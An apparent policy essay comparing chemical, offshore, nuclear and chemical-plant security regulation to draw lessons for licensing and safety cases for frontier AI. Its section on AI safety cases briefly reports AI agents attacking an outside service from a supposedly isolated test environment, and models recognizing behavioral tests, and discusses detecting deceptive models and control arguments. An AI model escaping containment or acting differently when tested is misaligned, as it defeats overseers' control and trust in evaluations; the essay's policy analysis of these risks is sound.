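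EPA could therefore order tests without any sign of danger if exposure was high enough. But it had to issue a formal rule each time, which took 2 to 10 years and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In about 30 years, it ordered tests of only about 200 chemicals. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances*, the agency had received test results for 22 chemicals by 1991 and had assessed 13 of them. It concluded that three were dangerous but restricted none of them, because it did not consider the risk significant or unreasonable.

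Companies had little reason to run the missing tests themselves, as Figueroa and colleagues' model would predict. The act required them to report any data suggesting a substantial risk, so a company that ran no tests had nothing to report.

A law that lets regulators act only on evidence of risk can thus keep them from getting that evidence. EPA needed evidence of risk to restrict a chemical, but often could not get it without tests it had no power to order quickly. An AI law would have the same defect if officials could examine a frontier model only after showing that it might be dangerous. GAO proposed letting EPA require tests of any chemical that companies made in large enough amounts, then use the results to decide whether to restrict it. A legislature could likewise require tests of all the largest AI models and restrict only those that do badly.

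New chemicals received only a weak review. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before it began production, and could go ahead if the agency did not act in time. Companies introduced about 700 new chemicals a year, and only about 15% of their notices included any health or safety test data. When data were missing, EPA used computer models that compared the new chemical to similar molecules. By the mid-2000s, the agency had taken some action to limit exposure to about 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. Once production began, a company could usually make more of a chemical or sell it for new uses without telling EPA.

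### The asbestos ruling

EPA had plenty of evidence on asbestos and still failed. It began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that no level of exposure was known to be safe. In 1989 it ordered companies to phase out almost all asbestos products. It expected the ban to save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if future lives were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

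Asbestos companies sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The act required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Smith (1991) wrote for the court that the agency had compared only two situations, no further regulation and a complete ban. The court said EPA should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked upward, calculating the costs and benefits of each.

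Smith also objected that parts of the ban cost far too much for the lives they would save:

| Product | Lives saved by 2000 (EPA's estimate) | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $43 million to $76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $72 million to $106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $14 million to $54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $7 million to $8 million |

These products accounted for only a few of the lives the ban was expected to save. Nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit came from banning asbestos in brakes and similar parts, at a much lower cost per life, and Smith wrote that the court might have upheld that part if cost had been the only issue. But EPA had not studied whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would work in older cars designed for asbestos, despite credible evidence that they could increase road deaths. It also had not weighed the cancer risk from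 PVC, the likely substitute for asbestos pipe. The ban itself might therefore have killed people, which illustrates Sunstein's objection to precaution.

EPA could have corrected most of these faults. The costs per life saved were so high partly because the agency counted only deaths avoided by 2000, although asbestos cancers take decades to appear. Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, defends the ruling as an example of how courts can prevent wasteful regulation, and for shingles and pipe he has a good case. But EPA did not produce a better version of the ban. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long regarded the act as a dead letter after the ruling.

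By 2009, EPA had used the act to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, including asbestos. All five rules date from before the 1991 decision. The decision seems to have stopped a program that was already very slow, at one restriction every three years.

### REACH: no data, no market

Europe once had a similar exemption for older products. Under the law before REACH, companies had to test new substances but could go on selling about 100,000 that were on the market by 1981. This gave them a reason to keep using an old chemical even if a new one might be safer. REACH ended the exemption in stages. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it, and the data it must supply increase with the amount:

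| Tonnes per company per year | Deadline for substances already on sale | Examples of data added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | May 31, 2018 | skin irritation, gene mutations |
| 10 to 100 | May 31, 2018 | 28-day toxicity study, safety assessment |
| 100 to 1,000 | May 31, 2013 | 90-day toxicity study, effects on the fetus |
| 1,000 or more | November 30, 2010 | further studies of reproduction and development |

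Companies had to register known carcinogens and some other very hazardous substances by 2010, even in smaller amounts. Companies that sell the same substance normally register it together and share the data, which saves money and avoids repeating animal tests.

By the last deadline, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations covering about 21,500 substances. The European Commission's 2018 review estimated that the first two rounds cost companies €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion. About 100 times as many substances were registered as EPA ordered companies to test. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many registrations relied on old studies or on predictions from similar substances, and US companies had also supplied some data voluntarily.

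A company can register a substance without anyone having approved it. The European Chemicals Agency first checks only whether the file is complete, not whether the data are good. If the agency raises no problem within three weeks, the company can start selling. REACH therefore requires companies to produce evidence but still treats a lack of objection as permission to sell.

Substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, can face a much stricter rule. Once officials place one on the authorisation list, companies must stop using it by a set "sunset date" unless they have permission for a particular use. According to Stephenson, a company can get permission by showing either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Each permission has its own review date. The authorities can also restrict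 substances that are not on the list, but they have to show that the risk is unacceptable, much as EPA does.

### Incomplete safety files

Many of the files companies submitted were poor. In 2018, the European Chemicals Agency examined 286 registration files in detail and found that about three-quarters lacked important safety information. It had picked many of them because they looked suspicious, so the rate for all files was probably lower. German government scientists did a broader screening of files on high-volume substances and judged about a third inadequate. A file can fail because of one missing study, so a failed file is often still more informative than no file.

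One common weakness was an unconvincing claim that a substance would behave like a similar, already tested one. EPA made the same kind of comparison for new US chemicals, but in Europe the company makes it and avoids paying for a test if officials accept the comparison.

Enforcement against bad files was also weak. REACH originally required the agency to check only 5% of files, which the EU raised to 20% in 2020. When a file failed, the agency usually just ordered the company to supply the missing information. Suppose the missing test costs €100,000. A company that omits it has a 5% chance of having to pay for it later, an expected cost of €5,000. To remove the saving, the authorities would have to fine each company they catch at least €1.9 million on top of the cost of the test. If they check 20% of files, a fine of €400,000 is enough.

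A duty to supply data therefore does not ensure that the data are good. A law requiring AI developers to submit safety cases would have the same problem if officials only checked that each one had all its sections. Because there would be far fewer frontier models than chemicals, a regulator could read every safety case closely. But it would need staff who could recognize a weak argument, and a penalty larger than what a developer saved by submitting one.

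### The 2016 US reform

In 2016, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to amend the 1976 act. EPA must now reach a formal finding on every new chemical before anyone can make it. If the agency misses its 90-day deadline, the company has to keep waiting, whereas under the old law it could start production. Congress also made it easier for EPA to order tests and dropped the requirement that it choose the least burdensome measure. In 2024, EPA finally banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that US companies still imported.

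However, the reform introduced licensing by default without REACH's duty to supply data. Companies do not have to submit a basic set of tests with each notice, so EPA often has to make a finding with little evidence. If it has too little, it can restrict the chemical until the company provides more.

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* gives the outcomes by fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Not allowed, at least until tested | Withdrawn by the company |
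|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80 | 271 | 6 | 128 |
| 2019 | 267 | 79 | 2 | 54 |
| 2021 | 79 | 53 | 4 | 48 |
| 2023 | 20 | 86 | 0 | 39 |
| 2024 | 40 | 132 | 10 | 34 |

A court later canceled nine of the ten prohibitions from 2024. From the reform to April 2025, EPA allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions, and kept only 23 off the market. The new rule has therefore mainly led EPA to restrict chemicals rather than ban them.

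Of the new chemicals EPA allowed, 77% had no restrictions in 2019, compared with 19% in 2023. The law was the same, and new chemicals are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in four years, so most of the difference probably came from how officials under two presidents interpreted the law. Requiring a finding before sale ensures that officials make a decision, but it leaves them a lot of freedom over how strict to be.

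The reform did less about existing chemicals. EPA must keep at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way, each with a basic deadline of three years. At that minimum pace, it would need more than 6,000 years to evaluate the 42,000 or so chemicals in active use, though many of them may not need a full evaluation. EPA must still prove that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk before it can restrict it. In September 2026, the court that had struck down the asbestos ban canceled EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the judges found that substantial evidence did not support the agency's risk assessment.

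### The backlog

From 2017 to 2022, EPA typically finished less than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main US trade association, counts 453 new chemicals under review on May 28, 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year.

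EPA has far more notices pending than its 90-day deadline allows. In April 2025, it had 427 pending and had completed 216 in the previous fiscal year, a rate at which clearing them would take about two years. Companies submitted 192 notices that year. To decide that many within 90 days each, EPA could have only about 48 pending at a time.

The council argues that the delays leave factories idle and push companies to develop new chemicals abroad. It is particularly worried about computer chips, batteries and defense materials. It also points out that companies submit fewer new chemicals than before the reform, and EPA recorded a decline from 450 notices in fiscal 2017 to 192 in 2024. But the sharpest drop, from 413 to 202, came in 2019, just as EPA raised the fee for most companies from $2,500 to $16,000. Some of the decline may therefore be due to the fee rather than slow reviews.

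EPA says that the 2016 reform increased its workload about fivefold, because it had previously issued formal findings on only about 20% of new chemicals and dropped the rest from review, and that the program's budget stayed essentially flat for six years. Companies also cause some of the delay. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 pending notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. EPA also has to redo assessments when companies change their plans, for example by increasing the amount they intend to produce. EPA told GAO that it missed deadlines mainly because it lacked resources, including staff. GAO found that the agency had contributed to the problem by not planning properly how to recruit and keep the staff it needed.

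These explanations reduce EPA's share of the blame, but the wait still costs a company with a safe chemical just as much. Congress gave the agency five times as many decisions to make without funding enough staff to make them. Legislators could easily repeat this mistake with an AI licensing law, because qualified reviewers would be scarce and AI companies could pay them much more than the government does.

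### Reform in 2026

Republicans in Congress proposed changes to the act in early 2026. A House draft would make it harder for EPA to take extra time over new chemicals (Borst, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*, 2026). A narrower Senate draft would change how EPA reviews new chemicals and let it charge fees for another 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). Environmental groups called the Senate version "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken the act (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

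The two parties agree on more than this suggests. *Hearing shows partisan divide over TSCA reforms* (Borst, 2026) reports that House Democrats strongly opposed their chamber's draft but accepted that the law may need some adjustment. The American Chemistry Council's *The Foundation Is Set* (2026) notes that Paul Tonko, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee responsible, called the backlog the central problem with new chemicals.

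Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes a Republican rewrite unlikely. *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) suggests that the outgoing Congress might still renew EPA's fees but probably won't make larger changes. Some groups think EPA already approves too much. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two of them sued in August over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors.

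In Europe, the Commission promised a revision of REACH in 2020 and was still preparing its proposal at the start of 2026.

### What the comparison can show

The EU adopted its asbestos ban in 1999 under older rules that required authorities to justify it. REACH took effect eight years later, so the ban cannot be credited to REACH. In the United States, asbestos use fell by more than 99% between its 1973 peak and the 2024 ban. Lawsuits bankrupted many manufacturers, and workplace limits made asbestos more expensive to use. Liability and other regulation achieved much of what EPA had tried to do, though too late for people who had already inhaled the fibers.

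The two systems also affect each other because large chemical companies sell in both markets. A test done for REACH can reveal a hazard to a US company or regulator, and a European restriction can lead a company to change its product everywhere. The US system may therefore look safer than it would be without Europe's data requirements. The courts also differ in that American judges examine EPA's evidence on chemicals unusually closely, so part of the agency's difficulty comes from judicial review rather than the burden of proof.

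Nobody has measured how much healthier REACH has made Europeans. The Commission's 2018 review only projected potential benefits, of around €100 billion over 25 to 30 years. Cancers caused by chemicals can take decades to appear, and doctors can seldom tell which exposure caused a particular case. Researchers could learn more by measuring specific chemicals in people's blood before and after a restriction, and comparing the change with that in countries without the restriction. This method would still miss the harm from chemicals that nobody has thought to measure.

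## Offshore platforms and nuclear reactors: safety cases and reviews by the calendar

A company that registers a chemical under REACH must supply data. The operator of an oil platform in British waters must also supply a safety case, an argument that the data show the platform is acceptably safe. European nuclear regulators go further by requiring reactor operators to reassess their plants every ten years, even if nothing has gone wrong. Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, sometimes combined with regular reassessment.

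### The Piper Alpha fire

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental Petroleum. On July 6, 1988, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from one of its pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing. When a second pump failed, they started the first, and gas escaped around the plate and exploded. The platform's firewalls were not designed to withstand a blast. The fire spread, and high-pressure gas pipelines burst. The disaster killed 167 people, many of them in the living quarters, waiting for helicopters that could not land.

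The government had regulated platforms mainly through detailed rules about equipment. According to Energy Voice, a trade news site, those rules gave oil companies little incentive to assess the particular risks of each workplace. A government inspector visited Piper Alpha the month before the fire and missed serious weaknesses, including in the system for telling each shift what was under repair.

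Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The government adopted this requirement in 1992 and put the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, in charge. Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it often takes a major accident to draw attention to gaps in regulation. Britain's safety case requirement applies without waiting for a sign of danger, but it was adopted only after the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

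### What an operator must argue

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). An operator must show that:

- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it has assessed the likelihood and consequences of each accident, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risk;
- its management system is good enough to keep it and its contractors within the law;
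- it has adequate arrangements for audits.

The operator of a production platform must normally submit the safety case at least six months before starting work, and may not start until the regulator accepts it. A slow regulator therefore delays the platform, whereas under REACH the regulator's silence counts as permission.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A small part of an invented one might read:

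- Claim: a gas fire near the compressors would not kill anyone in the living quarters.
- Argument: the wall between them would hold back the fire for longer than people need to escape.
- Evidence: the wall lasted 60 minutes in a furnace test, and everyone reached the lifeboats within 25 minutes in drills.

The claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. If the fire began with an explosion, as on Piper Alpha, the wall might fall at once. People might need much longer than 25 minutes at night in thick smoke. Because the argument is explicit, an assessor can look for such gaps, which would be harder to find in a file of test results alone.

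Operators must thoroughly review each safety case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. They must also revise it when they make a major change to the installation, and the regulator must accept the revision. The rules combine time-based and event-based review. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, the regulator is most likely to order an extra review if it suspects that the case no longer matches the platform. It can also suspend a case if the operator does not make acceptable revisions, and the platform must then stop operating.

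However, the regulator's original acceptance of the safety case has no expiry date. The operator does the five-yearly review itself and can keep working unless the regulator intervenes. On the same terms, an AI developer would need the regulator's permission to begin but would not have to renew it after each review.

### Did the rules make platforms safer?

British platforms have had no disaster comparable to Piper Alpha since the rules took effect in 1993, but this is weak evidence that the rules worked. If such disasters happened at random, once every 25 years on average, and the rules made no difference, there would still be about a 27% chance of none in 33 years.

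Ordinary accidents are more common and therefore more informative. Oil and Gas Advancement, a trade publication, reported eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15 in the UK offshore industry, which then had about 34,000 workers. That figure leaves out helicopter crashes, one of which killed 16 people in 2009. Leaks of oil and gas, which can lead to a disaster, have declined over the past two decades. The *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026), from the industry's trade association, OEUK, gives preliminary figures of no major leaks in 2024 or 2025. Significant leaks, the next most serious kind, fell from 27 to 19.

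Safety cases are only one possible reason for the improvement. *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels* (Vinnem, 2023) finds that fatal offshore accidents have become much rarer around the world, including in countries with different rules. *Economic and Policy Perspectives in Health, Safety and Environment* (Kemp and Acheampong, 2020) attributes the industry's better record to newer technology and greater awareness of risk. Piper Alpha also frightened companies into changing. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) surveyed 21 companies, and nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Of the other 12, ten gave most of the credit to Cullen's report.

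That evaluation reported a "substantial reduction in risk", but it relied on risk calculations from a limited number of the companies' own safety cases. A company that underestimated its remaining risk would have appeared to improve. The costs are clearer. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast.

HSE's next broad review relied on opinions. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review*, found that 20 of 21 operators and other companies, 12 of 14 worker safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors considered safety cases the most effective way to control major hazards. Companies that pay for a rule are unlikely to support it this widely if they find it useless. But the samples were small, and people who have worked under one system for decades may not judge the alternatives well. Moving 320 installations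 to the 2015 version of the rules cost companies about £43 million, or roughly £134,000 per installation.

Leaks like the one that destroyed Piper Alpha are still a danger. In December 2025, HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) named failures to isolate equipment, for example during maintenance, as one of the main causes of leaks. Minutes from HSE (2025) record that leaks increased in 2024 and that officials had downgraded some significant gas leaks because of where they occurred or how likely they were to escalate. A union representative at the same meeting reported maintenance backlogs and workers who were afraid to raise concerns. A regulator might miss both problems if it only read safety cases.

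### When a safety case assumes its conclusion

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air pipe. BAE Systems had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have prevented it. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the Ministry of Defence's project team still approved the work. The team was part of the organization that flew the aircraft, so nobody had to convince an outside regulator.

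Haddon-Cave also criticized safety cases in general. Many were too long, and companies often paid consultants to write them with little help from the people who used the equipment. His main criticism was that someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. He also proposed that they be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system.

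The length of safety cases is still a problem offshore. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) describes the typical British safety plan as several hundred pages long. Thompson and Taylor question the value of documents that reach 800 pages. The one operator who disagreed in Burger's survey called the safety case something "that few people read".

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger remedy than a new name. Independent experts would write a separate risk case against an AI system, and the regulator would hear both sides before deciding, much as in a trial. The regulator could pay the critics, so that at least as much expert effort went into finding flaws as into defending the system. This directly addresses the tendency of safety case writers to look for favorable evidence. But the critics would need access to the developer's models and records,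 and the regulator would have to find enough experts who do not work for the companies.

### Reviewing a reactor every ten years

A safety case can also become outdated as equipment wears out and engineers learn more about hazards. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a full safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years, and EU law has required one at least that often since 2014. Operators examine the condition of the equipment, possible floods and earthquakes, how staff run the plant, and lessons from accidents elsewhere. They compare the plant with both current standards and those that applied when it was built.

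French reactors have no fixed closing date, so the ten-yearly review is the main occasion for deciding whether they can continue. The fourth review of France's 32 oldest operating reactors covers their operation beyond 40 years. The regulator wanted the state-owned operator, EDF, to bring them as close as reasonably possible to the safety of its newest design. In February 2021, it set conditions for all 32, including:

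- a way to spread and cool a molten core, so that it would not melt through the concrete base;
- an extra system for removing heat from the reactor building after an accident;
- an additional means of cooling the pool that holds used fuel;
- better protection against extreme earthquakes and floods.

Each reactor then needs its own inspection and decision. The first was Tricastin 1, which EDF shut down from June to December 2019 for inspection and upgrades. The regulator approved its continued operation in 2023. EDF could complete some of the remaining upgrades several years after the inspection, so part of the benefit arrives about halfway to the next review. The scheduled date ensured that the review started, but did not ensure that the plant met the new standard quickly.

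In 2020, EDF estimated that refurbishing and upgrading its reactors would cost €49.4 billion from 2014 to 2025, or about €850 million for each of the 58 reactors it had when the program began. This figure overstates the cost of the reviews because it includes replacing worn parts and making improvements after the Fukushima accident. Long inspections also reduce electricity output. If a 900-megawatt reactor is offline for four months longer than refueling requires, it loses about 2.6 million megawatt-hours, worth €130 million at €50 per megawatt-hour.

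The scheduled inspections find dangers that no one has noticed. In 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection at another French reactor, Civaux 1, EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes that had not leaked. EDF then shut down other reactors to check them, and its French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, partly because of these shutdowns. They were unusually expensive because Europe was short of gas that year. Nobody knows whether the cracks would have caused an accident, but rules that required checks only after an incident would have left them in place until a pipe leaked or broke.

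### The American alternative

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally relied on continuous inspection by staff based permanently at each plant, instead of reviews every ten years. It licenses reactors for 40 years and can renew the licenses for 20 years at a time. Congress chose 40 years largely for economic and antitrust reasons, not because engineers expected reactors to become unsafe at that age.

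The American license renewal covers less than the French review, even though American licenses expire and French ones have no end date. The NRC mainly checks the environmental effects and the operator's plans for managing the aging of long-lived parts, such as the reactor vessel. It does not reconsider whether the whole design meets modern standards. If the owner applied for renewal at least five years before the license expires, the plant can also keep running past that date until the NRC decides. Indian Point 2 in New York ran this way for about five years, from 2013 to 2018.

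The NRC has ordered its largest upgrades after accidents. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators misunderstood what was happening, but no one made sure that other plants learned from this warning. In 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted. The NRC then required better control rooms, training and emergency plans. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it required portable pumps and generators, better instruments in fuel pools, and stronger vents on some reactors.

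Davis-Besse also shows how late a system based on inspections and events can detect a danger. In 2001, after workers found dangerous cracks at another plant, the NRC told similar plants to check for them. It let Davis-Besse postpone its inspection from December until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The cracks at the other plant led to the discovery in time, but inspectors had been based at Davis-Besse the whole time the hole was growing.

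The American approach has a cost advantage. The NRC must normally show that an upgrade would substantially improve safety and that the benefit justifies the expense, unless the upgrade is necessary for adequate protection or for compliance with existing rules. Plants therefore don't have to replace equipment merely because a newer design is better, but the regulator bears the burden of proof. Accident records cannot show which country's approach is safer, because neither country has had a reactor meltdown since 1980.

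### Japan's 40-year limit

Japan had ten-yearly reviews before Fukushima, but they did not prevent the disaster. In February 2011, regulators approved another ten years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, after a review that concentrated on aging equipment. Flooding was the more urgent danger. A month later, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the plant, which had defenses designed for waves of less than 6 meters. The operator's own staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 meters was possible.

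In 2012, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. Owners closed several older reactors because the upgrades needed for an extension would have cost too much. A 2023 law loosened the limit by excluding time that a reactor spends offline for reasons such as safety reviews and court orders. It also let the industry ministry, instead of the nuclear regulator, decide how long reactors may operate. A reactor that was offline for 12 years could now run until 72 years after it first started. The regulator must still review each reactor's condition at least every ten years once it is 30 years old.

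Supporters of the change could point out that radiation damages a reactor vessel much less when the reactor is off. But concrete, cables and other parts still age, and designs become more outdated. One of the regulator's five commissioners voted against the change, objecting that no new scientific finding justified it.

| | France | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a reactor may run | no fixed limit | 40 years, renewable for 20 at a time | 40 years, extendable by 20 plus some time offline |
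| Scheduled review | whole plant, every ten years | mainly aging and environmental effects, at renewal | aging, at least every ten years after year 30 |
| Upgrades to newer standards | at each ten-yearly review | mostly after events, usually with a cost test | whenever the regulator raises its standards |

Closing a safe reactor is a false positive, and it can cause deaths too. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in 2019 that Japan's nationwide shutdown after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident, because higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less in winter. Their estimate is for the sudden closure of all reactors, not for closures under the 40-year limit.

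### Four arguments that an AI system is safe

Wasil and colleagues took the idea of affirmative safety partly from nuclear regulation. They cite the requirement that a reactor design be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They want AI developers to show that their models behave well in tests and also to show that they understand those models. For example, a regulator could mix deceptive models with honest ones that give identical answers, and ask the developer to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. A developer that failed could not rely on the same methods to show that its own model was honest.

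Clymer and colleagues explain how a developer could build a full safety case. The developer would describe the system and its intended use, list the unacceptable outcomes, and argue that each is sufficiently unlikely. It would consider parts of the system separately, then how they might cause harm together. If the limit on the risk of catastrophe were 0.1%, for example, and there were four separate routes to one, their risks would have to average no more than 0.025%. The total would still leave out any route nobody had thought of.

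They divide the possible arguments into four kinds. Events in 2026 have made the first three harder to use for the most capable models:

| Argument | What the developer must show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | OpenAI judged that Astra could break into many well-protected systems |
| Control | restrictions would stop the model from causing one | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a supposedly isolated test environment |
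| Trustworthiness | the model could cause one but would not | models increasingly recognize tests of their behavior |
| Deference | a reliable AI adviser judges the model to be safe | the developer must first show that the adviser is trustworthy |

Clymer and colleagues expected this progression. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but only for weaker models, because a model that can do half of all intellectual work will probably have some dangerous abilities. They think the main kinds of trustworthiness argument will probably need fundamental research advances. None of the 16 examples they discuss gets top marks for being practical, convincing and applicable to very powerful systems all at once.

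Approval of a model would last only for a set period, after which the regulator would have to reassess it. Auditors would monitor the model during that period, and the regulator would withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the safety case. This would be stricter than the British offshore rules, under which acceptance does not expire. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) combines scheduled and event-based checks for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches humans at all intellectual tasks. Staff would report on risks at regular intervals, after each set increase in computation, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The project would also need an affirmative safety case before each new stage of development.

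### Does the burden amount to a ban?

Platform operators could write safety cases because engineers already understood how gas burns and steel weakens. Critics of an affirmative safety burden for AI object that nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models, so a law that demanded proof would be a ban. If officials approved models anyway, developers might submit thousands of pages that establish little about catastrophic risk, an expense that large companies could afford but small ones might not.

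Developers can't prove that an AI system is safe, but a regulator could accept evidence of varying strength. British offshore and nuclear operators have to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", not eliminate it. An AI regulator could accept a simple argument that a weak model is unable to cause serious harm, and require stronger evidence as capabilities grow. It could also require less evidence for a limited release than for a general one. Some US bills would have independent assessors check the developer's work. Clymer and colleagues think several moderately strong arguments can together bring risk below an acceptable level, but arguments that share a weakness, such as reliance on the same test, add little to each other.

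Such a system would not ban AI in general, because most models could pass. It might still block the most capable models, or the regulator might approve them on weak evidence because so much money was at stake. The Nimrod case suggests that weak evidence can be accepted even when nobody intends to deceive.

A numerical limit would make it harder for officials to lower the standard quietly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds now that are "good, not perfect", with a margin of safety for uncertainty. But it acknowledges that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may cover a very wide range. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and experts' estimates for a model run from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100. The limit alone does not determine whether the regulator should approve the model. If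 the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, the regulator should reject it, because the evidence does not rule out a risk 1,000 times the limit.

Even in nuclear power, calculated risks need a margin. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged or destroyed five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is two and a half times the 1-in-10,000 limit that Wasil and colleagues cite, though many of those reactors did not have to meet it. An AI developer has much less experience to draw on when calculating a risk 10 times smaller.

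Some supporters of placing the burden of proof on developers would accept a ban on models that developers cannot show to be safe. Wasil and colleagues agree with US government guidance that if an AI system poses unacceptable risks, development should stop until people can manage them. On this view, a developer's inability to produce evidence is a reason to wait. Waiting would also give companies a strong financial reason to pay for the missing research. The harm from waiting depends on how long the research takes, what people lose without the models, and whether less careful developers continue elsewhere.

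Britain avoided an immediate offshore shutdown by giving existing platforms two and a half years to get their safety cases accepted. Legislators could similarly let current AI models stay in use while requiring safety cases for new ones. A transition period would help if developers mainly needed time to gather evidence and write it up. But if they need scientific advances that nobody can schedule, the requirement would become a ban when the period ended, so legislators should decide beforehand whether they are willing to enforce it.

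## Laws that expire: US chemical-plant security, surveillance and AI preemption

A missed review leaves a reactor running, but a missed expiry date changes the law. The effect of that change depends on whether a permit or a safety rule expires:

| What expires | If nobody acts | Who needs the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A permit, such as a US reactor license | the activity must stop | people who want the activity to continue |
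| A safety rule, such as the US security standards for chemical plants | the activity continues without the rule | people whom the rule protects |

A government power that expires works like a permit, because officials lose it unless lawmakers renew it. US surveillance law has such an expiry date, and the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, a US bill on AI, would have one too. Other expiry dates, such as the one for drug user fees, affect only an agency's funding.

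### Chemical plants since July 2023

In 2006, Congress created a program to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants that hold them. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, sites had to report to the government if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. Officials identified the high-risk sites, approved a security plan for each and inspected the sites. Congress first authorized the program for three years, then repeatedly renewed it, often in annual funding laws, for a total of almost 17 years.

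In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the program again. The Senate could pass the bill quickly only if no senator objected. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, and the program expired before the Senate returned from its summer break. *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023), from Chemical Facility Security News, reproduces the government's notice to about 3,300 high-risk sites that the standards no longer bound them.

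The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, lost almost all its authority over these sites at once. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* explains that it could no longer inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals or follow their own security plans. It could only offer voluntary help and encourage sites to keep their security measures.

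Before the law lapsed, CISA was conducting about 160 inspections a month, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). More than a third of inspections had found a security gap, according to Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*. If both rates had continued, CISA would have done about 6,400 more inspections by late November 2026 and found gaps in more than 2,100 of them.

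CISA had also been checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's list of suspected terrorists. CISA estimated that in the first four months after the lapse, companies decided without this check whether to give about 36,000 people access to dangerous chemicals. Companies cannot do the check themselves because they don't have the list. Federal News Network reported that a CISA official called the check "an inherently governmental function".

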